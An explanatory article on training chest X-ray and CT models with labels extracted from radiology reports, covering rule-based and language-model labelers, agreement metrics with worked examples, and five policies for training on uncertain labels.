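# Cross-modal weak supervision: training a model on labels computed from data it never sees

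## What the rules see and what the model sees

Cross-modal weak supervision trains a machine-learning model on one kind of record using labels computed from another kind. In the standard medical example, the model takes an X-ray image, and the labels come from the radiologist's report on that image. Dunnmon, Ratner and colleagues (2020) gave the method this name in *Cross-Modal Data Programming Enables Rapid Medical Machine Learning* and tested it on chest and knee X-rays, head CT scans and brain-wave recordings. Its main appeal is that it saves labor. Labeling a large training set by hand can take physicians years of working time, while the hospital's archive already holds the reports.

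*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) includes a four-line report on a chest X-ray from Stanford Hospital. The radiologist found nothing unusual in the outline of the heart or the middle of the chest. The lungs showed a diffuse net-like pattern, which an atypical infection or long-standing scarring can produce, but no consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material). There was no pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) or pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). In the last line, the radiologist noted some wear in the lower spine and old fractures of the right ribs.

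The CheXpert labeler, a program built from hand-written rules, searches those lines of the radiologist's report for phrases on a list. It has fourteen categories to fill. Fracture gets a 1. Pneumothorax gets a 0 because the radiologist ruled it out. Pneumonia gets a "u" for uncertain because the radiologist gave infection as only one of two possible explanations. Seven categories stay blank, including enlarged heart.

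The text is not used after this point. The researchers attach the labels to the image, shrink the image to 320 by 320 pixels, and adjust a neural network's weights so that its output for "fracture" on this image moves toward 1. They repeat this over a collection of more than 200,000 images. An old rib fracture may no longer be visible at that size, and no step of the training checks whether it is. Once trained, the network takes a new film that has no report yet and returns a probability for each finding. A typical use, according to Dunnmon and colleagues, is sorting films by urgency before any radiologist has looked at them.

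Some notation pins the arrangement down. Each case is a pair: an auxiliary input $x_a$, the record the rules read (here the report), and a target input $x_t$, the record the model reads (here the image). Each case also has a true label $Y$, say 1 for abnormal and −1 for normal, which nobody has written down. A labeling rule $\lambda$ (the literature's term is "labeling function") takes $x_a$ and returns 1, −1, or 0 when it abstains. Its output is the weak label $\tilde{y}$, a label that no expert has checked against the case. The target model $f$ gets its weights $w$ from

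$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w} \sum_{i} \ell\left(f(x_t^{(i)}; w),\ \tilde{y}^{(i)}\right), \qquad \tilde{y}^{(i)} = \lambda(x_a^{(i)})$$

where $\ell$ is a penalty for missing the label and the sum runs over the cases on which the rule did not abstain. The report enters only through $\tilde{y}$. $Y$ does not enter at all.

A sample rule from Dunnmon and colleagues shows how much $\tilde{y}$ can differ from $Y$. It labels a report abnormal if the report contains a word starting with "pneumo". On the Stanford report, the rule would fire on "pneumothorax", a condition the radiologist had just excluded. The label would still be correct, because the pattern in the lungs is abnormal. Nobody would rely on that rule alone, and cross-modal data programming is designed to merge the output of several such rules.

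Weak supervision can also be used within one kind of record, as in text classification, where the rules and the model are applied to the same document. A text model trained on labels from the "pneumo" rule could relearn the rule, including its mistakes, by detecting the prefix. An image model has no access to the prefix, so it can match the labels on new cases only if something in the images tends to occur with the word.

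A multimodal model, by contrast, takes both the image and the report as input. It might well be more accurate, but it cannot run until the radiologist has written the report, which already contains an answer.

### What is in a radiology report, and what its author knew

The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, revised in 2025, suggests a format that most chest X-ray reports roughly follow. The Indication, or clinical history, gives the reason for the examination. The Comparison lists the earlier examinations that the radiologist consulted. The Findings describe what the image shows, and the Impression gives a short conclusion, with a diagnosis where possible. *Structured reporting*, an essay on how radiologists write, adds that the Impression relates the findings to the referring doctor's question. Newer templates keep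 the same basic structure, such as the one for cancer imaging in *The LELEX initiative to enhance cancer imaging communication* (2026).

The radiologist who writes a report knows more than the image shows. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) explains that radiologists at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston have a brief text on the patient's underlying condition, the reason for the examination and the prior imaging, and can view older films beside the new one. Their reports sometimes include this extra knowledge. *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) reprints a report that ends in a "left post biopsy pneumothorax", though the film shows only the air and not the biopsy. *Diagnostic Captioning* (Pavlopoulos, Kougia and colleagues, 2021), a survey of programs that draft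 reports, includes a report whose Findings open with "No change", from a dataset that does not include the earlier examination.

The model could use some of this knowledge too. The doctor's request exists before anyone takes the X-ray, and Pavlopoulos and colleagues point out that a program could take the indication and the comparison as inputs, although the systems they surveyed did not. Whether a text counts as auxiliary depends on whether it will be available when the model runs.

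The request also affects what the radiologist mentions. If it reads "cough and fever", the report should specifically address pneumonia, according to *The written radiology report*, an article in a trade journal. Nothing similar obliges the radiologist to comment on the size of the heart. Guidelines differ on whether to list normal findings. *Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports*, a review of six guidelines, found only three that recommend it. So when a report doesn't mention a finding, it is unclear whether the finding is absent. In *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024), an expanded release of the Stanford data, 79 percent of images have no mention of an enlarged heart in the text given to the labeler, and only 5 percent have an explicit denial. A project that counts "not mentioned" as "absent" therefore gets most of its negative labels for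 this finding from text that doesn't mention it.

The labels also depend on which section of the report the rules use. Irvin and colleagues had good reason to take labels from the Impression, since 187,575 of the 187,711 Stanford reports have one and only 47,328 have a Findings section. But a radiologist may record a finding in the longer Findings section and omit it from the Impression. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) describes this happening with a patient's enlarged heart.

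Two radiologists could agree completely about a film and still produce different labels for the image model because they chose different words. The rating guide in *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) treats two reports as clinically equivalent when one says "airspace opacity" where the other says "consolidation", because the treating physician would act the same way on either. The CheXpert labeler, however, has separate categories for lung opacity and consolidation.

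### Three things a label can be true of

$Y$ could stand for any of three quantities, because the label "edema" (here, fluid in the lungs) can be true of the text, the picture or the patient.

The report label is a person's or program's reading of what the radiologist wrote about the finding. Rereading the report is enough to check it. A weak label can contradict even the report it came from. One report reprinted by Wang and colleagues describes lungs "without infiltrate or effusion", but their text-mining program still labeled the image Infiltration.

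The image label is what radiologists record when they look at the image alone. For the CheXpert test set, Irvin and colleagues had radiologists label 500 studies without seeing the patient's history or any earlier films, and treated the majority vote of five of them as correct.

Neither the report nor the film can establish for certain what the patient has, so other evidence is needed. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, mention a Japanese collection of 247 chest X-rays in which a later CT scan confirmed the nodules (small round spots in the lung). Labels of that quality are rare, and the collection is tiny by current standards. For some conditions, such as pneumonia, the film could never be enough. Irvin and colleagues kept pneumonia on their list "despite being a clinical diagnosis", using the label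 for images that suggest an infection.

In one case from Jain and colleagues, the report and the film were labeled differently for edema. The report's Impression reads, in part, "decreased pulmonary edema", so the report label is positive. Radiologists who saw only the film marked edema as absent. Another radiologist, given both, explained that "decreased" implies a comparison with something earlier, which the film readers did not have. The radiologist who wrote the report may have seen a faint remainder of fluid by knowing where to look. Or the fluid may have cleared and the report kept the old diagnosis, since Jain and colleagues note that reports carry diagnoses forward from earlier studies. We can't tell from the two labels whether the patient still had fluid in the lungs that day.

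Reports can also omit findings that are visible in the image. Intensive care patients have repeated chest X-rays, and radiologists often don't mention an enlarged heart unless it has changed. If the labeling rules treat an unmentioned finding as absent, the label from the report is negative while the label from the image is positive. The patient probably does have an enlarged heart, but the diagnosis depends partly on how the patient was positioned for the X-ray.

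Researchers train on report labels because they can get hundreds of thousands of them, but hardly anyone wants to predict the report itself. A hospital that wants a model to take the first look at an image needs the image label, and one that wants to find sick patients needs to know whether the patient has the disease.

### Measuring agreement

Olatunji, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports*, had one group of radiologists label 1,000 chest X-ray studies from the images and another group label the same studies from the reports. For the broadest question, whether anything at all was abnormal, their counts give this table (the 489, the 78 and the "normal" totals follow by subtraction):

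| | Image readers: abnormal | Image readers: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report readers: abnormal | 489 | 194 | 683 |
| Report readers: normal | 239 | 78 | 317 |
| Total | 728 | 272 | 1,000 |

With the image label as the reference, sensitivity (also called recall) is the share of truly positive cases that the label being evaluated marks as positive, here 489 of 728, or 0.67. The false-positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that it marks as positive, here 194 of 272, or 0.71. Precision is the share of the cases it marks as positive that are truly positive, here 489 of 683, or 0.72.

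F1 combines precision and sensitivity in their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.72 \times 0.67}{0.72 + 0.67} = 0.69$$

Cohen's kappa compares the agreement observed with the agreement two readers would reach by chance. The two groups agreed on 489 + 78 cases, a share of 0.567. If each had handed out its verdicts at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed on 0.728 × 0.683 + 0.272 × 0.317 = 0.583 of them. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest gain possible:

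$$\kappa = \frac{0.567 - 0.583}{1 - 0.583} = -0.04$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these two groups did slightly worse than chance. Their F1 still looks quite respectable because it ignores the 78 true negatives. When most cases are positive, a careless labeler can get a high F1 just by labeling cases "abnormal" often.

These counts are an extreme case. The team deliberately chose studies that mostly had something abnormal in the report, and readers can easily disagree about whether a minor finding counts as "anything abnormal". For support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, Jain and colleagues found a kappa of 0.74 between report readers and image readers. One kind of error can also be much more common than the other. *Labelling imaging datasets on the basis of neuroradiology reports* (2020), which checked 500 head MRI cases, found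 a very low false-positive rate but poor sensitivity for some findings, including bleeding, usually because the report didn't mention them.

All of these measures apply to yes-or-no answers. An image model outputs a score, which is usually evaluated with AUROC, the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose a model gives two films with a pneumothorax scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three films without one scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The positive film scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a positive and a negative film, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it. For the same reason, a hospital can't use AUROC alone to work out how many false alarms to expect at a given cutoff.

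A labeler's score is hard to interpret without knowing which reference labels it was measured against. Chambon and colleagues tested CheXbert, a language model that labels reports, on the Impression sections. Its F1 averaged 0.93 over fourteen labels when compared with labels from radiologists who had read the reports, but only 0.34 when compared with labels from radiologists who had looked at the images. The two test sets are small and differ in size (339 and 154 studies), but that can hardly explain such a large gap. The labeler was good at recovering what radiologists had written, but much of that did not match what other radiologists saw in the images.

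### From hospital archives to public datasets

Public collections of chest X-rays were small until 2017, when Wang and colleagues searched the archive of the NIH Clinical Center, the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health, for reports naming any of eight common diseases. They released 108,948 images with text-mined labels as ChestX-ray8, and soon extended the set to 112,120 images and fourteen findings as ChestX-ray14. It became the standard benchmark, but Irvin and colleagues later objected that a program had labeled the test images too, so a high score could mean only that a model agreed with the program. Their 2019 set, CheXpert, has 224,316 images from 65,240 patients, an explicit label for uncertainty, and test images read by radiologists. *PadChest* (Bustos, 2019) presented more than 160,000 images from a Spanish hospital, with physicians labeling 27 percent of the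 reports and a neural network the rest. In the same year, Johnson and colleagues released the 377,110 images of MIMIC-CXR together with their reports. ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert had been released without reports, so anyone outside Stanford who trained on CheXpert had the images and labels but not the sentences the labels came from, until Chambon and colleagues published its reports in 2024. The four collections supplied most of the 592,580 frontal X-rays gathered for *CXR-LLaVA*, a 2025 language model that interprets chest X-rays.

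## How labels are read out of a written report

The CheXpert labeler supplied training labels for two of those four collections, CheXpert itself and MIMIC-CXR, so anyone who trains on them also trains on its mistakes. Its only component that learned from data is an off-the-shelf grammar parser. Irvin and colleagues arranged the labeler's rules in three stages.

### Three stages from sentence to label

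The first stage finds mentions. Several radiologists compiled a long list of phrases their colleagues use for each observation, and the program searches the Impression for them. In the Stanford report with the net-like lung pattern, "infection" counts as a mention of pneumonia. The program misses any phrase that isn't on the list. *CheXbert* (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes a report that misspelled cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) as "cariomegaly", and the labeler left that category blank.

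The second stage classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, which requires some analysis of grammar. Early versions of NegEx, an older tool, looked for findings within a few words of a negating word. *NegBio* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2017) gives an example where this fails: "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion". The words "pleural effusion" are too far from "clear", so NegEx doesn't mark the effusion as negative. NegBio, the tool behind the NIH labels, first turns the sentence into a dependency graph, which links each word to the word it grammatically depends on. One of its rules then marks any finding attached to "clear" through "of" as negative, however many words come between them.

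A labeler needs to detect negation because radiologists so often write that a finding is absent. When Peng and colleagues searched a public collection of reports for disease terms and ignored negation, only 13.8 percent of the findings they extracted were ones the radiologist had reported as present. Adding NegEx raised that to 77.2 percent, and NegBio to 89.8 percent.

The CheXpert labeler uses the same kind of graph but checks each mention for uncertainty, then for negation, then for uncertainty again. The first rule that matches decides the class. If no rule matches, the mention counts as positive.

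The third stage merges the mentions of each finding, since a radiologist may mention a finding several times and the image needs one label for it. The label is positive if any mention is positive, uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain, and negative if all are negative. A finding with no mention stays blank.

These defaults lean toward calling a finding present. An unmatched mention becomes positive, and a positive mention outranks all others, so one denial in unfamiliar wording can produce a false positive. Smit and colleagues found that the labeler marked a fracture as present in "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture" because no negation rule fit the phrasing.

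Some published tables include blanks in their negative counts. Irvin and colleagues list 89 percent of studies as negative for pneumonia, but Smit and colleagues, using the same labeler on Stanford reports, count only 1 percent as explicitly negative.

### "Cannot exclude pneumothorax"

Suppose a radiologist writes "cannot exclude pneumothorax". The first stage finds "pneumothorax". One of the negation rules matches "exclude" followed by a finding, since a radiologist who has excluded a condition considers it absent. If the negation rules ran first, this rule would set the label to 0, although the radiologist had declined to rule the condition out. Irvin and colleagues therefore put a "cannot exclude" rule in the pass before negation, which marks the mention as uncertain.

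NegBio had no rule for this. Peng and colleagues list "Findings cannot exclude increasing pleural effusions" among its errors, but they disagree with the Stanford team about the right answer. In their view the two negatives cancel out, so the effusion should be positive. A labeler that returned "uncertain" would be correct by one team's standard and wrong by the other's. (What a training program should do with an uncertain label is a separate problem.)

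To test the labeler, two radiologists marked each observation in 1,000 reports as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned, and settled disagreements by discussion. None of the reports came from patients whose studies the team had used in development. Irvin and colleagues then calculated F1 for detecting mentions, negation and uncertainty. For mentions, any label counts as positive and a blank as negative. Only a 0 counts as positive for negation, and only a "u" for uncertainty. The table gives the NIH labeler's score first and the CheXpert labeler's second, for the seven findings that both cover. It starts with the finding where the uncertainty score rose most from the NIH labeler to CheXpert's.

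| Finding | Uncertainty (NIH / CheXpert) | Negation (NIH / CheXpert) | Mention (NIH / CheXpert) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.167 / 0.762 | 0.971 / 0.977 | 0.993 / 1.000 |
| Pneumonia | 0.250 / 0.817 | 0.703 / 0.750 | 0.660 / 0.992 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.211 / 0.727 | 0.000 / 0.909 | 0.647 / 0.973 |
| Consolidation | 0.438 / 0.924 | 0.879 / 0.981 | 0.996 / 0.999 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.661 / 0.936 | 0.526 / 0.833 | 0.976 / 0.998 |
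| Edema | 0.535 / 0.796 | 0.873 / 0.962 | 0.978 / 0.993 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.553 / 0.707 | 0.951 / 0.971 | 0.985 / 0.996 |

Both programs detect mentions of most findings well, but they differ most on uncertainty. Detecting uncertainty was still the CheXpert labeler's weakest task, with an average F1 of 0.770 across its categories, compared with 0.899 for negation and 0.948 for mentions.

The Stanford test favored the newer program, the CheXpert labeler, because the reports came from the hospital it was built for and the radiologists marked them by a list of conventions drawn up beforehand. *ChestPheNoT* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared several labelers on 685 reports from Boston, and NegBio was slightly ahead, with an F1 of 0.844 for findings that were present against 0.836 for the CheXpert labeler. If both studies ran NegBio the same way, much of the CheXpert labeler's lead in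 the Stanford test probably came from a better fit to Stanford's wording.

### Learning from labeled reports

Rules cover only the wordings their writers anticipated. Smit and colleagues instead used BERT, a neural network that had already learned general patterns of language from large amounts of text. They first trained it to reproduce the CheXpert labeler's output on Stanford reports. They then trained it on 1,000 reports that radiologists had labeled by hand, along with copies of those reports machine-translated into German and back to vary the wording ("rib fracture" might come back as "broken ribs").

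After the first step, in which it trained only on the rules' output, the network could already label some cases the rules missed. It correctly labeled a finding that "cannot be entirely excluded" as uncertain, although no rule covered that phrase, and it coped with the misspelling "cariomegaly". It also made new mistakes, such as labeling edema as uncertain in "acute and/or chronic pulmonary edema", probably because of the "or". Overall, it was barely better than the labeler it had learned from, with an F1 of 0.755 against 0.743 on 687 Boston reports.

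The hand-labeled reports helped more. The finished model, CheXbert, scored an F1 of 0.798 on the same test, with the largest gains on pneumonia and fracture. This F1 averages over positive, negative and uncertain labels, so it can't be compared with the table above. CheXbert also correctly labeled a heart described as "slightly larger but still within normal range" as not enlarged, a case that both the rules and the first-step network had got wrong.

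A radiologist scored 0.805 on this test. The answer key was a second radiologist's labels, so the score measures how well two specialists agree on what the same sentences mean. When a labeler scores 0.80, the test can barely distinguish its errors from differences of opinion. *Automated Extraction of Unstructured Post-SBRT Toxicity Data from Radiology Reports* (2026) used a language model to find side effects of radiotherapy and encountered the same limit.

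### Large language models as labelers

CheXbert needs labeled reports for every finding it covers. A large language model can work from written instructions, so adding a category may require only another line in the prompt. It also misses fewer unusual phrasings. *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026) compared a rule-based method with large language models on report sentences about change over time. The rule-based method had 98.5 percent precision but 71.2 percent recall. The language models improved on it mainly by finding what it had missed, and the best raised accuracy from 90.2 to 95.9 percent.

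A larger model isn't always a better labeler. On the Boston reports in the comparison by Yu and colleagues, CheXbert, with about 110 million parameters, beat two prompted models with around 70 billion each at detecting findings that were present. Both larger models beat CheXbert on a second set of reports, which used a different labeling scheme. The two larger models are from 2024, and newer ones might well do better.

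Uncertainty is still the hardest class to label. Every system that Yu and colleagues broke down by status, including CheXbert, did worst on it in all three test sets. Part of the problem is that definitions of uncertainty differ. A radiologist who writes "heart size is stable" is comparing the heart with an earlier film without saying whether it is enlarged. Irvin and colleagues count this as uncertain, as did the people who labeled two of the test sets that Yu and colleagues used. But Yu and colleagues did not count "stable" as a sign of uncertainty in their instructions to a second language model, which checked the evidence their own labeler had quoted from the reports. The checker approved only 42 percent of the passages quoted for uncertain findings.

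The way uncertain labels are handled can also greatly change measured agreement. In *GreenRFM* (2026), researchers compared a language model's labels with the official labels of Merlin, an abdominal CT dataset. Kappa was 0.94 when they left out uncertain labels and 0.43 when they counted them as negative. In the same paper, an expert audited 565 labels and marked 340 findings as present. Of those 340, the model marked 233 as present, 25 as absent and 82 as uncertain or missing. Counting those 82 as negative would turn nearly a quarter of the present findings into false negatives.

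### Checking the labels of CT-RATE

Language models can also check labels that already exist. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026) checked the labels in CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans with reports and labels for 18 abnormalities. They had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, label each abnormality as present or absent in 24,434 reports, and told it to count possible findings as present and unmentioned ones as absent. Its labels matched the existing ones in 96.4 percent of cases, with a kappa of 0.884.

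That still leaves almost 16,000 disagreements among the 439,812 labels. About a third concern lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes), where kappa was only 0.309. In some of the existing labels, any mention of small lymph nodes seems to have been counted as disease.

A radiology fellow checked samples of the disagreements against the report text, and a board-certified radiologist reviewed the decisions. Excluding a few cases where both labels were defensible, they sided with GPT-5.4 in 91 of 99 disagreements about lymph nodes and 72 of 97 about other findings. This is good evidence that the old lymph node labels need replacing, but for the other findings, switching to GPT-5.4's label would have introduced an error in about a quarter of these disagreements.

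These samples contain only disagreements, so they can't show how accurate either set of labels is overall. To measure this, Yamagishi and colleagues labeled 100 randomly chosen reports by hand. The existing labels scored an F1 of 0.938, GPT-5.4 scored 0.951, and a majority vote of three language models scored 0.960. The existing labels were already good, and with only 100 reports the differences are too small to rely on heavily.

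### Agreement without an answer key

In *Med-AR*, Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues (2026) wanted labels for many more findings than CheXpert's fourteen. They gave the same 1,000 reports to seven language models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, and measured how well the models agreed.

Raw agreement would have been almost meaningless, because a typical report mentions only a few of the findings on a long list. About 98 percent of the report-and-finding pairs were negatives that the models shared, so two models could disagree about every finding that either marked as present and still agree 98 percent of the time. Kappa corrects for this, and it averaged about 0.83 between pairs of models, or 0.87 after the researchers merged related labels. Much of the remaining disagreement was about names. When a model failed to use the label "effusion", it used "pleural effusion" instead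 in 95 percent of cases.

No radiologist labeled these reports, so the kappas measure whether the models agree with one another, not whether they are right. If all seven took "heart size is stable" to mean a normal heart, they would agree perfectly and, by the Stanford conventions, all be wrong. Shared errors like this are quite plausible, because the models worked from the same prompt and probably learned from much of the same text. Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend treating the labels as weak supervision. They chose Gemini 3 Flash to label the full datasets because it tended to include more findings than the others. Without expert labels, we can't tell how many of those extra findings were correct and how many were false alarms.

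### What better reading cannot add

For some kinds of report, existing extraction methods leave little room for improvement. Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports*, used a language model to extract the degree of narrowing in each heart artery from CT reports. The model's labels matched radiologists' reading of the reports with a kappa of 0.97 (in a version that penalizes near misses less), and even simple text-pattern matching reached about 0.95.

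Many of the patients had invasive angiography, the reference test for blocked arteries, within 90 days. The labels from the CT reports disagreed with the angiography results about whether there was a serious blockage in 476 of 1,641 arteries, or 29 percent. A language model had also extracted the angiography results from reports, so some of the disagreements could come from errors in that extraction. But in a smaller group of arteries where radiologists had also checked the reading of the CT report, the model had read that report correctly in 38 of 42 disagreements, so a better labeler would have produced the same labels in those 38 cases.

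A radiologist can also overlook a finding and leave it out of the report, in which case even a perfect labeler can only leave it blank. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, studied 478 chest X-ray reports from an emergency department in Seoul, where the median report was five words long. Three chest radiologists rated each report, and 13.9 percent of their ratings recorded a clinically significant miss that they considered unacceptable. That share may be unusually high, because a national strike had increased the workload of the radiologists writing the reports for part of the period.

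## Turning hedged statements into training targets

A labeler that correctly reads a hedged sentence outputs "u" for uncertain, but the loss function needs a number. In the CheXpert training set, the number chosen affects many labels. Irvin and colleagues list consolidation as uncertain in 12.8 percent of studies and positive in only 6.8 percent. For pneumonia the shares are 8.3 and 2.4 percent, and for atelectasis both are just under 16 percent. Radiologists hedge much less about pneumothorax, which is uncertain in 1.4 percent of studies and positive in 9.2 percent.

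### What a hedge can mean

Radiologists hedge for reasons besides uncertainty. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* lists fear of legal trouble and a wish to soften the impact of a finding or leave room for reinterpretation as the patient's condition develops. A radiologist can therefore write "possible" before a finding they have little doubt about.

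"Possible atelectasis" could express real doubt, or it could be a polite way of naming the most likely finding. "Atelectasis versus consolidation" is a differential diagnosis, a list of competing explanations for the same shadow on the film. The radiologist is sure that something is there but not what it is. The CheXpert labeler marks both findings as uncertain, so the labels no longer record that one of the two is probably right.

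Readers also disagree about how much certainty a word expresses. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) cites a survey in which 4.9 percent of radiologists took "possibly" to mean a probability of at most 5 percent, 17.6 percent put it between 10 and 25 percent, 16.9 percent put it between 25 and 75 percent, and a few put it above 75 percent. Averages can vary much less than individual opinions. In *Communication in radiology*, a survey at a cancer center, individual rankings of such terms varied widely, but radiologists gave "suggestive of" a mean ranking of 7.8, and the physicians who receive their reports gave it 7.6.

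Hedges carry information about the patient. *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* found that the more certain a report sounded, the more often the patient turned out to have appendicitis. But some of the hedging was loose wording. When reviewers reread the reports against fixed thresholds of certainty, without looking at the scans again, the share of indeterminate reports fell from 15.5 to 12.0 percent.

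### Five policies for the uncertain label

Irvin and colleagues compared five ways to train on a "u". All of them use cross-entropy, a standard penalty for a predicted probability. If $p$ is the image model's probability for one finding and $y$ is the label, the penalty is

$$\ell(p, y) = -\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

For a positive label, the loss is $-\log p$, which is near zero when $p$ is near 1 and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0.

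The ignore policy (U-Ignore) leaves uncertain labels out of the sum. For a film $X$ with a label $y_o$ for each finding $o$, the loss is

$$L(X, y) = \sum_{o} \mathbb{1}\{y_o \neq u\}\; \ell(p_o, y_o)$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the label is certain and 0 if it isn't. The film still contributes to training through its other findings.

The zeros policy (U-Zeros) replaces every "u" with 0, so the penalty becomes $-\log(1-p)$. The ones policy (U-Ones) replaces it with 1, and the penalty becomes $-\log p$.

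Self-training (U-SelfTrained) takes two rounds. The researchers first train a model under the ignore policy until it stops improving. They then run it on the films with uncertain labels and replace those labels with its output $\hat{p}$, so the second round minimizes $\ell(p, \hat{p})$ on those films. Labels that were already certain don't change.

The last policy, U-MultiClass, treats "uncertain" as a third class. For each finding, the model outputs three probabilities, $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_u$, which add up to 1, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of the one that matches the label. At prediction time, the researchers drop the uncertain class and report $p_1/(p_0+p_1)$.

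### A hundred "possible" mentions

Suppose that 100 reports describe a finding as "possible", and that radiologists who look at the films would record it in 60 of them. The policies then have these effects:

| Policy | Target for the 100 films | Errors and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 | 60 present findings labeled absent |
| Ones | 1 | 40 absent findings labeled present |
| Ignore | none | no wrong labels, but 60 positives and 40 negatives lost |
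| Self-training | the first model's output | depends on the first model |
| Third class | "uncertain" | no wrong labels, but nothing to separate the 60 from the 40 |

Labeling every hedged finding 1 produces fewer errors than labeling every one 0 whenever more than half of the findings are present. If 20 of the 100 findings were present instead of 60, labeling them all 0 would produce 20 errors and labeling them all 1 would produce 80. Manzo and Ive (2025), in *Hesitation is defeat?*, tried assigning 0 or 1 at random with equal odds, for a model that reads reports rather than images. Random assignment would get 50 of the 100 labels wrong on average, however many of the findings were present.

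Ignoring the hedged films can bias the model unless the missing labels are a random sample. They usually aren't, because hedged films include many of the borderline cases that a model most needs in training. Self-training puts the same films back, but with targets from a model that never had labels for them. If that model's outputs on the 100 films average 0.3, the second round trains the new model to predict 30 positives where there are 60.

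A soft target avoids these problems on average. Suppose the model can't tell the 100 films apart and gives them all the same probability $p$. If we had the true labels, the total penalty would be

$$-\left[\,60 \log p + 40 \log(1-p)\,\right] = 100 \times \ell(p,\ 0.6)$$

so a target of 0.6 on every film gives the same penalty as the 60 ones and 40 zeros that we don't have. This works because $y$ enters the cross-entropy formula linearly, which means that averaging the labels and averaging the penalties give the same result. Setting the derivative to zero gives $p = 0.6$ as the minimum. Under the ones policy the minimum is at $p = 1$, and under zeros it is at $p = 0$.

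The same holds for each step of training. If a model uses a sigmoid function to turn a raw score into a probability $p$, each film pushes the score up in proportion to $y - p$, where $y$ is the film's target. When $p$ is 0.5, the true labels would push the score up by 0.5 on 60 films and down by 0.5 on 40, a net push of 10. A target of 0.6 would push it up by 0.1 on each of the 100 films, which also totals 10. Labeling every film 1 would push the score up by 50, and labeling every film 0 would push it down by 50.

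A target of 0.6 is still wrong for every film. If the images clearly show which 60 of 100 patients have the finding, the soft target pulls the model's output down on those films and up on the other 40. The soft target also keeps only the average of what a phrase might mean. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* represents phrases as distributions, because "exactly equal probability" and "maybe" could both mean about 50 percent but cover ranges of different widths. That width doesn't affect this loss, since a narrow and a wide distribution with the same mean give the same expected penalty.

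In practice nobody knows the 0.6 in advance, but a team could estimate it by having radiologists read a sample of the hedged films. If 60 of 100 sampled films are positive, the standard error is about 0.05, so the true share probably lies between 0.5 and 0.7. That estimate is precise enough to rule out 0 and 1 as good average targets.

### The CheXpert comparison

Irvin and colleagues tested the five policies on 200 studies. Three radiologists labeled the films as present, likely, unlikely or absent for each finding. The researchers counted "likely" as present and "unlikely" as absent, and took the majority vote. For each policy they trained the model three times, kept the ten best saved versions from each run, and averaged the outputs of all 30. These are the AUROCs:

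| Finding | Ignore | Zeros | Ones | Self-training | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.818 | 0.811 | 0.858 | 0.833 | 0.821 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.828 | 0.840 | 0.832 | 0.831 | 0.854 |
| Consolidation | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.937 |
| Edema | 0.934 | 0.929 | 0.941 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.928 | 0.931 | 0.934 | 0.932 | 0.936 |

They compared the best policy with the worst for each finding. For atelectasis, the ones policy was significantly better than the zeros policy (0.858 against 0.811, p = 0.03). For an enlarged heart, the third-class policy was significantly better than the ignore policy (0.854 against 0.828, p < 0.01). The other three findings showed no significant difference.

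Irvin and colleagues attribute the pattern to what radiologists usually mean by hedged phrases. They expect that "possible atelectasis" and "may be atelectasis" mostly name the most likely finding, so a label of 1 is usually right. They suspect the same of "possible mild pulmonary edema". The phrase "atelectasis versus consolidation" is very common in the reports, and when a panel reviewed films with such labels, it often decided that atelectasis was present and consolidation was not. Labeling both findings 1 would then be right for atelectasis but wrong for consolidation.

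Many uncertain labels for the heart come from borderline cases such as "minimal cardiac enlargement". Leaving them out removes the films where a normal heart is hardest to tell from an enlarged one. Phrases like "stable cardiac contours" don't give the heart's size, so neither 0 nor 1 is a sensible target for them, and a separate class at least avoids adding false labels.

These explanations are plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for them. The researchers chose the saved versions of each model by their scores on the same 200 studies, so some of the differences may be luck. Testing the best of five policies against the worst also makes a significant result more likely than testing a pair chosen beforehand. On the other hand, the test could easily have missed real differences. For consolidation, the gap of 0.040 between self-training and ones was not significant, although it is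 almost as large as the gap for atelectasis. The paper describes zeros as the best policy for consolidation, but in its results three other policies score slightly higher and only ones scores clearly lower.

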